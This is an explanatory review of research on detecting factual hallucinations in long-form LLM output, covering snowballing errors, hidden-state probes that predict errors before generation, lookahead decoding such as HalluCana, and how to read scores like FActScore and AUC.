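# Detecting factuality hallucinations in long-form text before they appear in the output

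## What is a factuality hallucination, and when can it be caught?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most of what current models write is fluent and much of it is correct, but some statements are false and read just like the true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student guessing in a hard exam, and argue that it persists because the usual training and testing reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty. A factuality hallucination is a false statement about the world presented as fact, such as a wrong birth date or a citation to an article that nobody wrote.

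Hallucination can also mean unfaithfulness, where the output contradicts or adds to a document that the user supplied, as when a model summarises a contract and gets a clause wrong. A summary can be faithful while repeating an error in its source, or unfaithful because it adds a true fact that the source lacks. *HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination by factuality alone, because a biography written from a model's memory has no source document. Detection is harder without a source, because a factuality detector can't compare each sentence with a given document as a faithfulness detector does. It must either search for evidence or look for signs of error in the model's own computation. A method that detects unfaithfulness well may therefore not detect factual errors well.

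### What a model computes while it writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model passes the user's prompt and its own unfinished answer through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the latest token to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the next step. In ordinary generation, the software never changes earlier tokens, and every later token depends on them.

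Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all candidates. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits; if four tokens have 25% each, it is 2 bits. High entropy marks an open choice, but not always a dangerous one, since the model may only be choosing between two harmless topics for its next sentence. Li and colleagues give the example of a sentence that places King Charles's birth in Buckingham Palace. The token "Palace" follows "Buckingham" almost automatically because the real choice came earlier, so its low entropy doesn't indicate whether the statement is true.

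A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest kind, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is a token's hidden state, w and b are learned from examples labelled true or false, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. p estimates the probability that the token belongs to a false name, date or citation. The model already computes h to generate text, so the probe adds almost no computation.

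### Why one verdict per answer is not enough

Much of the research on detection used short questions with a single answer that is either right or wrong. An answer of several paragraphs contains dozens of claims, usually a mix of true and false. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) split biographies written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, into single facts and checked each one. Excluding the opening sentence, the biographies contained about 60 facts on average, of which about 9% failed the check. Rejecting such a biography would discard about 55 correct facts to avoid five or six errors, so a useful detector has to identify where in the text the errors are.

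Length itself lowers factual precision. When Zhao and colleagues increased the requested length of biographies from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. They attribute the decline mainly to exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use details for which it has weaker support. Precision fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about a single topic than when it spread the same length over several.

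Figures for more recent models vary widely with the questions asked. Aigazine, a trade site reporting at second hand on OpenAI's own tests, gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 0.8% incorrect claims on prompts that resemble ordinary conversations, though 5.8% of the answers contained at least one major error. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, found hallucination rates from about 30%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, to about 80%. Newer models have since replaced these, and comparable figures for the models of autumn 2026 do not seem to be public. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, found support for 75% of claims on one set of fact-seeking prompts but only 37% on another, built from subjects that real users had asked chatbots about.

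### Does one error lead to the next?

If an early error makes later ones more likely, catching it early prevents more than one false statement. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and tested it with three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with certain attributes ever existed, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of cases, before any working out, and was usually wrong. It then gave a false justification for the wrong answer. For example, after answering that 9,677 is not prime, it wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When checked this way, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as false, and ChatGPT 67%. The conference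 version (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) added Llama 2 70B, which identified 94%. Most of these errors therefore came from the model continuing consistently with a wrong answer it had already given, not from missing knowledge.

Questions such as whether a number is prime invite a model to answer before it reasons, but biographies do not. Zhao and colleagues looked for snowballing, in which one error leads to others, in their GPT-4o biographies and found little. A fact was more likely to be false if the one just before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the link vanished beyond the next fact. With 9% of facts false, that correlation implies a risk of roughly 18% after a false fact and 8% after a true one. They then made the first sentence false, for instance by changing a birth date, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the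 second sentence and did not fall over the remainder as a whole. One plausible reason is that little else in a biography depends on the exact birth date, whereas a model that wrongly answers "No" about a prime number needs a false factorisation to support its answer.

Chakrabarti reports a stronger effect in open models of the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, a claim that followed a false claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false as one that followed a true claim. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors clustered more. Clustering does not prove that one error causes the next, since a hard stretch of subject matter would also produce several errors in a row. Chakrabarti reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by counting only answers that mix true and false claims.

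Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced that fact with the correct one, and had the model rewrite the rest. The share of answers with a later error dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors just as much, and when asked the question separately, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases. On obscure questions like these, the models had no hidden knowledge that a correction could bring out. Part of the drop may also come from selection, because the study used only answers that already had further claims based on the error.

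The pattern extends beyond single answers. *PHRBench* (2026) placed false premises in the prompts of 18 models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, although these errors came from the prompts rather than the models' own writing. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced later errors back to earlier ones in AI agents that carry out long research tasks. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started these chains occurred in the first third of the run.

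Snowballing does occur, but its size varies with how much of the later text depends on the first error, so it is not a sufficient reason for early detection by itself. Another reason is that a detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty has its best chance at the first error. Chakrabarti scored false claims with semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Scores were 28 to 34% lower for false claims that came immediately after another false claim than for the first in a run.

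### Five moments in one short biography

Suppose a user asks for a few lines on Marie Curie and a model answers: "Marie Curie came from Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She died in Paris in 1934." Only the place of death is wrong. Curie died in a sanatorium at Passy, in the French Alps.

Before the model generates the first token, a probe can read the hidden state at the prompt's last token and estimate whether the coming answer will be false. If the estimated risk is too high, the system can decline to answer. Training texts mention Curie very often, so the probe would probably estimate a low risk and the system would give the answer with the error in it. The probe also produces only one estimate for the whole answer, so it cannot single out the last sentence.

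The error can also be caught after the model has written "She died in" but before it chooses the next token, which might be "Paris", "Passy" or "1934". A lookahead method tests several candidates before choosing one. In HalluCana, the method of Li and colleagues, the model extends each of the three most likely tokens into a trial passage of eight tokens, and a probe scores the hidden state at the end. The method discards branches with very low scores, which keeps the incorrect "Paris" out of the answer if the probe works.

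Streaming detection uses a probe to score each token as the model produces it, so "Paris" should get a high score immediately or within a few tokens. Obeso and colleagues look for false entities (names, dates, places, citations) because these have clear boundaries in the token sequence. A system that checks full claims has to wait for the end of the sentence, because claims lack such boundaries. This is the fourth moment, when "She died in Paris in 1934" is complete and the system can check it with a search engine. The fifth moment comes after the whole text is finished, when the reader may already have read it. Post-hoc fact-checking can then extract every claim and look for evidence.

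A detector that reacts slightly late can still keep an error from the reader, because text can be displayed later than the model generates it. Lookahead already uses this gap, since it generates trial passages that nobody sees. A display buffer would do the same for ordinary output. Chat software could, for example, hold back the latest 20 tokens. If the detector raises an alarm within 20 tokens of "Paris", the software can delete the sentence before it appears on the screen. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the buffer delays the start of the answer by 0.4 seconds and does not slow the text after that.

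A buffered detector does not fit well into the usual categories. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), classes a method as detection if it finds a hallucination after it occurs and as prevention if it changes data or training beforehand. A buffered detector works by detection but has much the same effect as prevention. The software must delete the false words from the model's context as well as from the screen, or the following tokens will still depend on text the reader never saw.

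### Who can read which signals

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text. Anyone can apply them, even to text of unknown origin, but they usually need a model to write extra samples for comparison, which takes time and computation. Grey-box methods also use next-token probabilities, which some commercial services return for the most likely tokens. White-box methods use hidden states, which are available only to the company that runs the model or to people who run a model with published weights on their own machines. Most customers of closed models therefore can't use the early signals that take the least computation.

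Hallucinations can also be detected without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can detect false entities in text from other models, so an outsider can run a closed model's answer through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes a method that uses only the text. A second model writes possible next sentences, and errors in them serve as evidence about the sentence before them.

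### How to read the scores

FActScore rates a text by the share of its individual facts that a reference source supports. The Curie biography contains six facts (Warsaw, the 1903 prize, each of the two men who shared it, the year of death, the place of death), and five are supported, for a score of 83%. A biography that consisted only of "Marie Curie came from Warsaw" would score 100%, so the score means little unless we also know how much text it covers. The score also depends on the reference source. Zhao and colleagues had people check 786 facts using the whole internet, and FActScore, which relied on a single Wikipedia page, agreed with them only 70% of the time.

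A detector can be judged by its recall, the share of errors it finds, and its false-positive rate, the share of correct items it wrongly flags. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages to test the system that labels their training data, a language model with web search. The system found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Even at these rates, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, because true statements usually far outnumber false ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, ten of them false, the same rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 14 false ones.

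Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the alarm goes off. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures how often a random false item scores higher than a random true one. For example, suppose two false items score 0.9 and 0.6, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but an operator can't work out from it how many false alarms readers will get.

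## Can a false answer be predicted before the first word?

Before a model writes its first word, the only signs of whether its answer will be correct are in the hidden states it computed for the prompt. Several groups have trained classifiers that use these states to predict errors clearly better than chance. Nearly all of this work used short questions with a single right answer, so there is much less evidence for long answers.

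### Training a model to estimate what it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained Anthropic language models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and ten labelled "unknown". An extra output layer then learned to predict the label from the question's last token. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole model during this training, whereas most later work trains only a small probe and leaves the model unchanged.

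On new questions from the same trivia collection, TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.864. Its estimates were also well calibrated: when it estimated a 70% chance of answering correctly, it did so about 70% of the time. Both AUC and calibration weakened on other tasks. The AUC was 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for mathematical word problems and 0.606 for completing stories, although it was 0.928 for simple arithmetic. Adding arithmetic, Python and story completion to the training data raised the AUC for story completion to 0.853, which shows that much of the weakness came from narrow training.

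The estimate changes with what is in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, even though the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

### FactCheckmate's reading of the question

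*FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to open models without retraining them. Its classifier averages the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model. A two-layer neural network turns the resulting vector into a probability that the answer will be false. Averaging worked better than using only the last token, with 75.9% accuracy against 71.0% for Llama 3 8B at the same layer.

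To get training labels, Alnuhait and colleagues had each model answer questions from four collections and marked an answer as false unless it matched the reference answer exactly. They then balanced the data so that about half the answers were false and guessing would score 50%. As a ceiling, they trained a second classifier that also uses the hidden states of the finished answer. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy for three of the models.

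| Model | Input to the classifier | Natural Questions (Wikipedia facts) | MMLU (science exams) | MedMCQA (medical exams) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Question only | 71.8% | 91.9% | 72.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Question and answer | 72.8% | 91.7% | 77.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Question only | 74.5% | 91.8% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Question and answer | 83.3% | 93.1% | 81.7% | 76.2% |
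| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Question only | 77.1% | 79.6% | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Question and answer | 81.0% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 82.7% |

In the published version, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) summarise their results as over 70% accuracy before generation. Predictions made after seeing the answer are usually more accurate, by anything from one point to nine on Natural Questions. Small differences on the mathematics test set mean little, because it had only 156 questions and each figure therefore has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

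The MMLU results look inflated. Alnuhait and colleagues turned its multiple-choice questions into open ones by keeping only each question and its correct answer. A question that begins "Which of the following" is nearly impossible to answer without its options, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize such wording. The Natural Questions figures, between 70% and 79% for most models, are probably a better guide to how well the classifier works on factual questions.

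A classifier with 75% accuracy on balanced data would also be hard to use as a filter. If a model answers nine questions in ten correctly, a classifier that correctly labels 75% of the true answers and 75% of the false ones would block three true answers for each false one.

### Changing the hidden state before writing starts

FactCheckmate can also act on its prediction. When the classifier puts the chance of a factual answer at 0.3 or lower, a second network computes a correction vector and adds it to the hidden state at the prompt's last token:

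h̃ = h + g(h)

Here h is the original state, g is the second network and h̃ is the state from which the model produces its first token. The correction happens only once, and the model then writes as usual.

The second network learns from pairs of states. The starting point is the model's state after a question and its own answer, and the target is its state after the same question and the correct answer. If the model's own answer was right, the two states are identical and the network learns to add nothing. Training minimises the squared distance between the corrected state and the target. A variant adds random noise to produce up to 30 candidate corrections, and the classifier picks the one it rates most likely to lead to a factual answer.

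Alnuhait and colleagues report that outputs with the intervention are "34.4% more factual", meaning that the corrected model's average win rate was 34.4% higher than the uncorrected model's. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to each question and decided which was right, with ties allowed. The share of correct answers may have risen by much less. The researchers did not use exact matching for this test because it ignores partial improvements. If the right answer is "May 2024", a change from "2025" to "May" can win the comparison, even though "May" is incomplete.

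The researchers also instructed the judge, GPT-4o, to prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty over a wrong one. Asked who plays Angela's father in the television series *Boy Meets World*, the uncorrected model named William Daniels, who plays a different character. The corrected model wrote "(Unknown)", and the judge preferred that answer. This is better for a reader, but it is closer to abstaining than to recovering a fact. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed substantially with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

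Alnuhait and colleagues examined only one case closely, Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, and there the intervention rarely disturbed correct answers. The classifier flagged 9 of 185 correct answers, and only two of those became worse. But it missed 505 of 1,177 false answers, a recall of 57%.

Detection and intervention together increased generation time by an average of only 1.2% in three Llama models, over runs of 400 prompts each. Both happen once per prompt, so they would take up an even smaller share of the total time for a long answer.

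### Hard questions or missing knowledge?

A classifier that reads only the question could predict false answers without detecting what the particular model knows. It might have learned which questions are hard for every model. Such a classifier would still be useful on familiar kinds of questions, but it could fail on new kinds.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several shortcuts that help a classifier predict false answers from the question alone. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a classifier can score well by recognising history questions. It can also use the form of the question, because yes/no questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" as the only field of Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked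 in others. The classifier then learns to predict gaps in the answer key. Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract this from its full score. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts.

Alnuhait and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as an explanation for FactCheckmate's results by training the same classifier on word embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the model's first layer processes them. For Llama 2 7B on medical questions, accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to chance. They infer that question difficulty does not contribute to their results.

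The control does not support such a strong conclusion. Averaged word embeddings record roughly which words occur in a question but not how they combine, and difficulty often depends on the combination. "Which city is the capital of France?" and "Which city was the birthplace of France's third finance minister?" share much of their vocabulary. A model's later layers could encode that the second is obscure, and the classifier could detect that. We would therefore expect the control to score near chance whether the classifier detects difficulty or the model's own knowledge. Alnuhait and colleagues also ran the control on only one model and one collection, and not on MMLU, where a shortcut seems most likely.

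A stronger control is to give a rival predictor the full question but nothing from inside the model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its probe averages the hidden states that preceded correct answers and, separately, those that preceded incorrect ones, then draws a line from the incorrect average to the correct one. A new question scores higher the further its hidden state lies in the "correct" direction along that line. The rival predictors learned from the same record of right and wrong answers, but they received a representation of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model.

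On new TriviaQA questions, the best rival did slightly better than the probe. A good score on familiar material can therefore come entirely from the question, so it is not evidence that a probe reads the model's knowledge. But when the researchers tested the methods on other factual datasets without retraining, the probe's AUC was higher than the best alternative's by 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people, 0.05 to 0.18 on which countries cities are in, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic gold medals. No method worked well on GSM8K's math word problems.

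The hidden states therefore contain something useful that the outside representation lacks. This could be the model's self-knowledge, but a 70-billion-parameter model may simply represent the obscurity of a person or city in a form that transfers better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the signal is weak in early layers and reaches full strength around the middle of the model, which is another reason not to conclude much from a failure on word embeddings.

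The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to give different models the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training texts, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions that only B got right and 40.9% on those that only A got right. General difficulty cannot explain why each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but the gap is only about six points.

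In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. A and B predicted A's results equally well, with an AUC of 0.863. B predicted its own results slightly better than A did, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846. *FacLens* (2024), which describes another probe that reads only the question, also reports that similar patterns precede false answers in different models. Most of what these predictors detect therefore seems to be difficulty shared between models, with a smaller part specific to the model.

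Later work on tasks other than answering factual questions compares probes with simple baselines from the start. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for a linear probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests, against 0.657 for a predictor that uses only prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares its probes with predictors based on word frequencies and word counts.

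### How often the training texts mention a subject

If shared difficulty explains much of the signal, that difficulty may depend on how often a subject occurs in the training texts. HalluCana, a system by Li and colleagues, tests this directly on biographies. Before generation, a three-layer network computes a score from the prompt's last hidden state, and the system declines requests with low scores.

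Li and colleagues trained two versions of this network on short trivia and Wikipedia questions that had almost no overlap with the people in the biographies. One version's labels recorded accuracy, meaning whether the model's answer matched the reference. The other version's labels came only from counts of how often groups of three named entities, such as Barack Obama, US president and 2008, appeared next to each other in the model's training corpus. Three entities together identify a specific context, here the 2008 election, better than a single name does. For questions with several such groups, the label used the geometric mean of their counts.

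An ordinary AUC requires each item to be labelled true or false, but a biography is partly both. Li and colleagues ranked the biographies by predicted score, removed them one at a time, lowest first, and tracked the average FActScore of those that remained. They scaled the result so that a random order gives 0 and a perfect order gives 100. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, the network trained on accuracy scored 44.2 and the one trained on corpus counts scored 48.1. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order.

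The four-point gap, measured on 183 biographies, is too small to show that corpus counts are the better label. More importantly, a network trained without any information about correct answers did at least as well as one trained on correctness. Li and colleagues conclude that the accuracy-trained network also mostly learns to recognise familiar contexts. Such probes may still detect other signals once the model has begun a specific statement.

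Using the score as a filter improves accuracy modestly and takes almost no extra computation. On another 500 biographies, Falcon's average FActScore was 25.4% when it answered every request. With the pre-generation filter alone, it answered 71.7% of them and the average rose to 30.3%. These figures imply that the declined biographies would have averaged about 13%, well below the ones the filter let through. But about 70% of the facts in the biographies it let through were still unsupported. HalluCana improves on this only by combining the filter with checks while the model writes.

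### Before the answer and after it

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) presents the newest of these methods and most directly compares reading the model before and after it answers. It starts from an ordinary linear probe and adds a few artificial tokens that don't correspond to words to the language model's input, usually about five at the beginning. Training adjusts the tokens' vectors together with the probe's weights, while the language model stays fixed, to make the risk of error easier to detect in the model's hidden states.

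Mrykhin and Malykh tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. When they applied both probes to the hidden states after the answer, the added tokens raised the AUC on trivia from 0.762 to 0.856 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.755 to 0.868 for the largest. When they applied the probe with the added tokens at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, it still beat the ordinary probe applied after the answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

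This comparison shows that ordinary linear probes miss much of the signal in the question, so their scores don't set an upper limit on what can be predicted in advance. It doesn't show that the answer adds no information, because it changes both when the probe is applied and how good the probe is. FactCheckmate's results on Natural Questions suggest that the answer usually does add information.

Training the improved detector took about 85 minutes on a graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and 27 hours for the largest model on mathematics, whereas an ordinary probe can be fitted in minutes once the hidden states are stored. The added tokens also change the hidden states that follow them, so a system would have to process the prompt twice, once for the detector and once for the answer, to keep the answer unchanged.

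Probes still transfer poorly to new material. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the three collections and tested them on the third, reading the hidden states after the answer. The improved probe scored 0.625 on trivia, 0.527 on medical questions and 0.516 on mathematics, the last two barely above chance. FactCheckmate also transferred poorly, with 58.8% accuracy on medical questions after training on MMLU and Natural Questions. The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues transferred better, but it was tested across collections of short factual questions that resemble one another more closely. An operator would need training questions close to those that users ask.

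### One score for many statements

Alnuhait and colleagues chose short answers partly because the error then starts at the first token of the wrong answer, which is easy to find. They note that finding where an error starts is much harder in a long text. Long texts pose a more basic problem for prediction before generation, because labeling an answer true or false is no longer useful.

Zhao and colleagues found that about 9% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies were false. If errors fell independently at that rate, about 0.3% of 60-fact biographies would be free of them (0.91 to the power of 60). Real errors are less evenly spread, but a prediction that a biography will contain a false statement would still be right almost every time, so it would be useless as an alarm. The prediction has to estimate the share of false facts, as in HalluCana, and it can then only help decide whether to write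 the whole answer, decline it or look for sources first.

Before the first token, even a perfectly accurate probe could not identify which sentence of a long answer will be false, because the model has not yet settled which facts the answer will contain. With some randomness in token choice, the same request about Marie Curie can produce one biography that gives her place of death and another that leaves it out. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on the share of correct answers among 30 attempts at each question, and a score for a long answer is likewise an average over the texts that the model might write.

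## How does lookahead test a statement before it is written?

Lookahead delays the test until the model is about to state a specific fact. The software takes several possible next tokens, has the model continue each one briefly, and scores the continuations before adding a token to the answer. Researchers first used the technique on an easier problem, in which the software had an exact target to look for.

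### From required words to source documents

A model normally picks each token on the basis of the text so far. Suppose a sentence has to include the word "snow". The model may still write "summer" because it is more likely than "winter" at that point, and afterwards there is no natural way to bring in the snow. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding*, took the remedy from A* search, a classic algorithm for finding paths. It ranks each possible step by

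f = s + h

where s is the score so far and h is an estimate of what is still to come. In their version, s is the log probability of the text already written. The estimate h comes from a trial continuation and measures how likely the required word is to turn up in it. "Winter" then beats "summer" despite its lower probability.

The method worked well when the requirement was explicit. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a very small set of examples to turn tables of data into sentences. With beam search, a standard method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts, the model included 73.6% of the required information. An earlier version of their method, which enforced the requirements without looking ahead, raised this to 97.6%, and adding lookahead raised it to 100%. In a separate test, text quality improved as the trial passages grew to about five to seven tokens,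 then declined. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of estimating further ahead.

Software can easily check whether a word is present. To check a statement it needs something to compare the statement with, and in summarisation the source document serves that purpose. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, chose each token of a summary by

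score = log P(summary so far) + w × h(completed summary, document)

where h measures how closely the completed trial summary matches the document, and w sets how much that counts. They let the model finish the whole summary for every candidate token, because the available measures of faithfulness work badly on fragments.

Human raters examined 200 summaries of news articles from each of two collections. On XSum, where plain beam search often added unsupported details, lookahead raised the share of summaries without a factual error from 43.5% to 56.5%. On CNN/DM, 98.0% of beam search summaries were already free of errors, so lookahead had little room to improve and reached 98.5%.

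Lookahead also took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 seconds when the model picked the most probable token each time. Wan and colleagues reduced the time by training a second model on the summaries that lookahead had produced. The second model took 0.49 seconds per summary without lookahead and kept a little over half of the improvement on one automatic measure of errors.

### How HalluCana chooses a token

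HalluCana, by Li and colleagues at Amazon, uses a probe in place of the source document. This probe resembles the pre-generation network trained on accuracy, but it reads the hidden state at the end of each trial passage. To train it, Li and colleagues turned each short question and its answer into a full statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris".

The system first checks the entropy of the next token. If it is below a threshold, the model simply continues, which saves computation and avoids testing tokens such as "Palace" after "Buckingham". If the entropy is above the threshold, the system takes the three most likely next tokens and extends each of them to a passage of eight tokens, or fewer if the sentence ends sooner. The probe gives each passage a score c between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the statement is more likely to be true. Each candidate token then gets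 an overall score:

score = p × c^α if c ≥ τ; otherwise the system removes the candidate

τ is the removal threshold, and α sets the weight of the probe's output. Li and colleagues call p the model's "logit score", but the formula only makes sense if p is a probability, since raw logits can be negative. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next token. If the system has removed all three candidates, it writes a full stop.

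The numbers in this example are invented. A model has written "She died in" about Marie Curie and assigns a probability of 70% to "Paris", 15% to "1934", 10% to "Passy" and 5% to everything else. The entropy is at least 1.3 bits, above an assumed threshold of 1 bit, so the system runs a test with τ = 0.3 and α = 1.

| Next token | Trial passage | p | c | p × c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
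| Paris | "Paris on 4 July 1934." | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 | Removed, since c is below 0.3 |
| 1934 | "1934 at the age of 66." | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 | Chosen |
| Passy | "Passy, in the French Alps" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Allowed, but scores lower |

Without the removal rule, "Paris" would have been chosen, with a score of 0.175, although the probe rated it the worst of the three. The rule also allows α to stay moderate. A higher α would also have prevented this choice, but it would let the probe override the model's own ranking everywhere else, including in choices unrelated to facts.

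The example also shows two ways an error can still get through. First, after "She died in 1934", the model may go on to write "in Paris", and the system then has to catch the same error again at the next choice. Second, if the model had given "Paris" a probability of 97%, the entropy would have been too low to start a test. HalluCana therefore only catches errors at points where the model is uncertain enough to trigger one.

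Li and colleagues measured how well the probe ranks individual sentences in biographies by Falcon-7B-Instruct, on the scale where 0 is a random order and 100 a perfect one. The probe scored 37.5, compared with 10.4 for the model's own token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT, which compares a text with further samples from the same model and needs much more computation, scored 48.8. A version of the probe trained only on how often the training texts mention a subject scored 23.1, although it had scored slightly higher than the full probe before generation. Once the model has begun a specific statement, its hidden states evidently contain useful information beyond familiarity with the subject.

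This test was run at the ends of sentences, which resemble the full statements in the probe's training data. In use, the probe often has to score a passage that stops mid-statement after eight tokens. Its accuracy may be lower on such passages.

### What the 500 biographies show

The main test used the 2023 model Falcon-7B-Instruct and 500 requests for biographies. FActScore is averaged over the answers each system gave, and an answer of fewer than 16 words counts as declined. The token count includes all trial passages and extra samples, and a token the model only reads counts half as much as one it writes.

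| Method | FActScore | Facts per answer | Requests answered | Tokens per fact | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 25.4% | 15.2 | 100% | 7.8 | 0.68 |
| Beam search | 29.9% | 11.7 | 94.2% | 53.4 | 1.01 |
| SelfCheckGPT as a filter | 32.6% | 15.3 | 66.9% | 298.5 | 1.36 |
| HalluCana, pre-generation filter only | 30.3% | 15.1 | 71.7% | 7.9 | 1.17 |
| HalluCana, lookahead only | 30.9% | 14.0 | 75.4% | 51.6 | 1.34 |
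| HalluCana, both | 36.0% | 14.4 | 56.3% | 47.1 | 1.69 |

The full system raised the average FActScore from 25.4% to 36.0%, but it answered only 56.3% of the requests. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the people about whom Falcon had the least information. SelfCheckGPT raised the average to 32.6% through such selection alone, withholding a third of the answers and leaving the rest unchanged. Lookahead itself also leaves people out. Plain generation answered every request, but lookahead without the filter answered only three quarters, presumably because forced full stops cut the remaining answers to fewer than 16 words.

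Counting facts per request, including declined requests, avoids this problem. These numbers can be calculated from the table. Plain generation gave about 3.7 supported and 11.5 unsupported facts per request, and the full system gave about 2.9 and 5.2. HalluCana therefore removed more than half of the unsupported facts and lost about a fifth of the supported ones. That is a good trade-off for a model as unreliable as Falcon, although almost two thirds of the remaining facts were unsupported.

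In the published version of April 2025, Li and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement in generation quality "by up to 2.5x". This refers to the quality index in the last column, which they designed themselves:

Q = Σ (F − 0.2) × n / (N × √r)

For each answer, F is the FActScore and n is the number of facts. N is the number of requests, and r is the share of them that the system answers. An answer counts against the system if fewer than 20% of its facts are supported. The square root rewards a system for giving fewer but more informative answers.

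The index rises from 0.68 to 1.69, a factor of 2.5, but this factor depends heavily on the choice of 0.2. Plain generation has a FActScore of 25.4%, only just above 20%, so its index is close to zero and even a modest gain is proportionally large. With 0.1 instead of 0.2, the factor would be about 1.3. With 0, false facts would not count and the two systems would be almost equal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the index reflects their own view of what makes an answer valuable and advise readers to look at the separate measures too.

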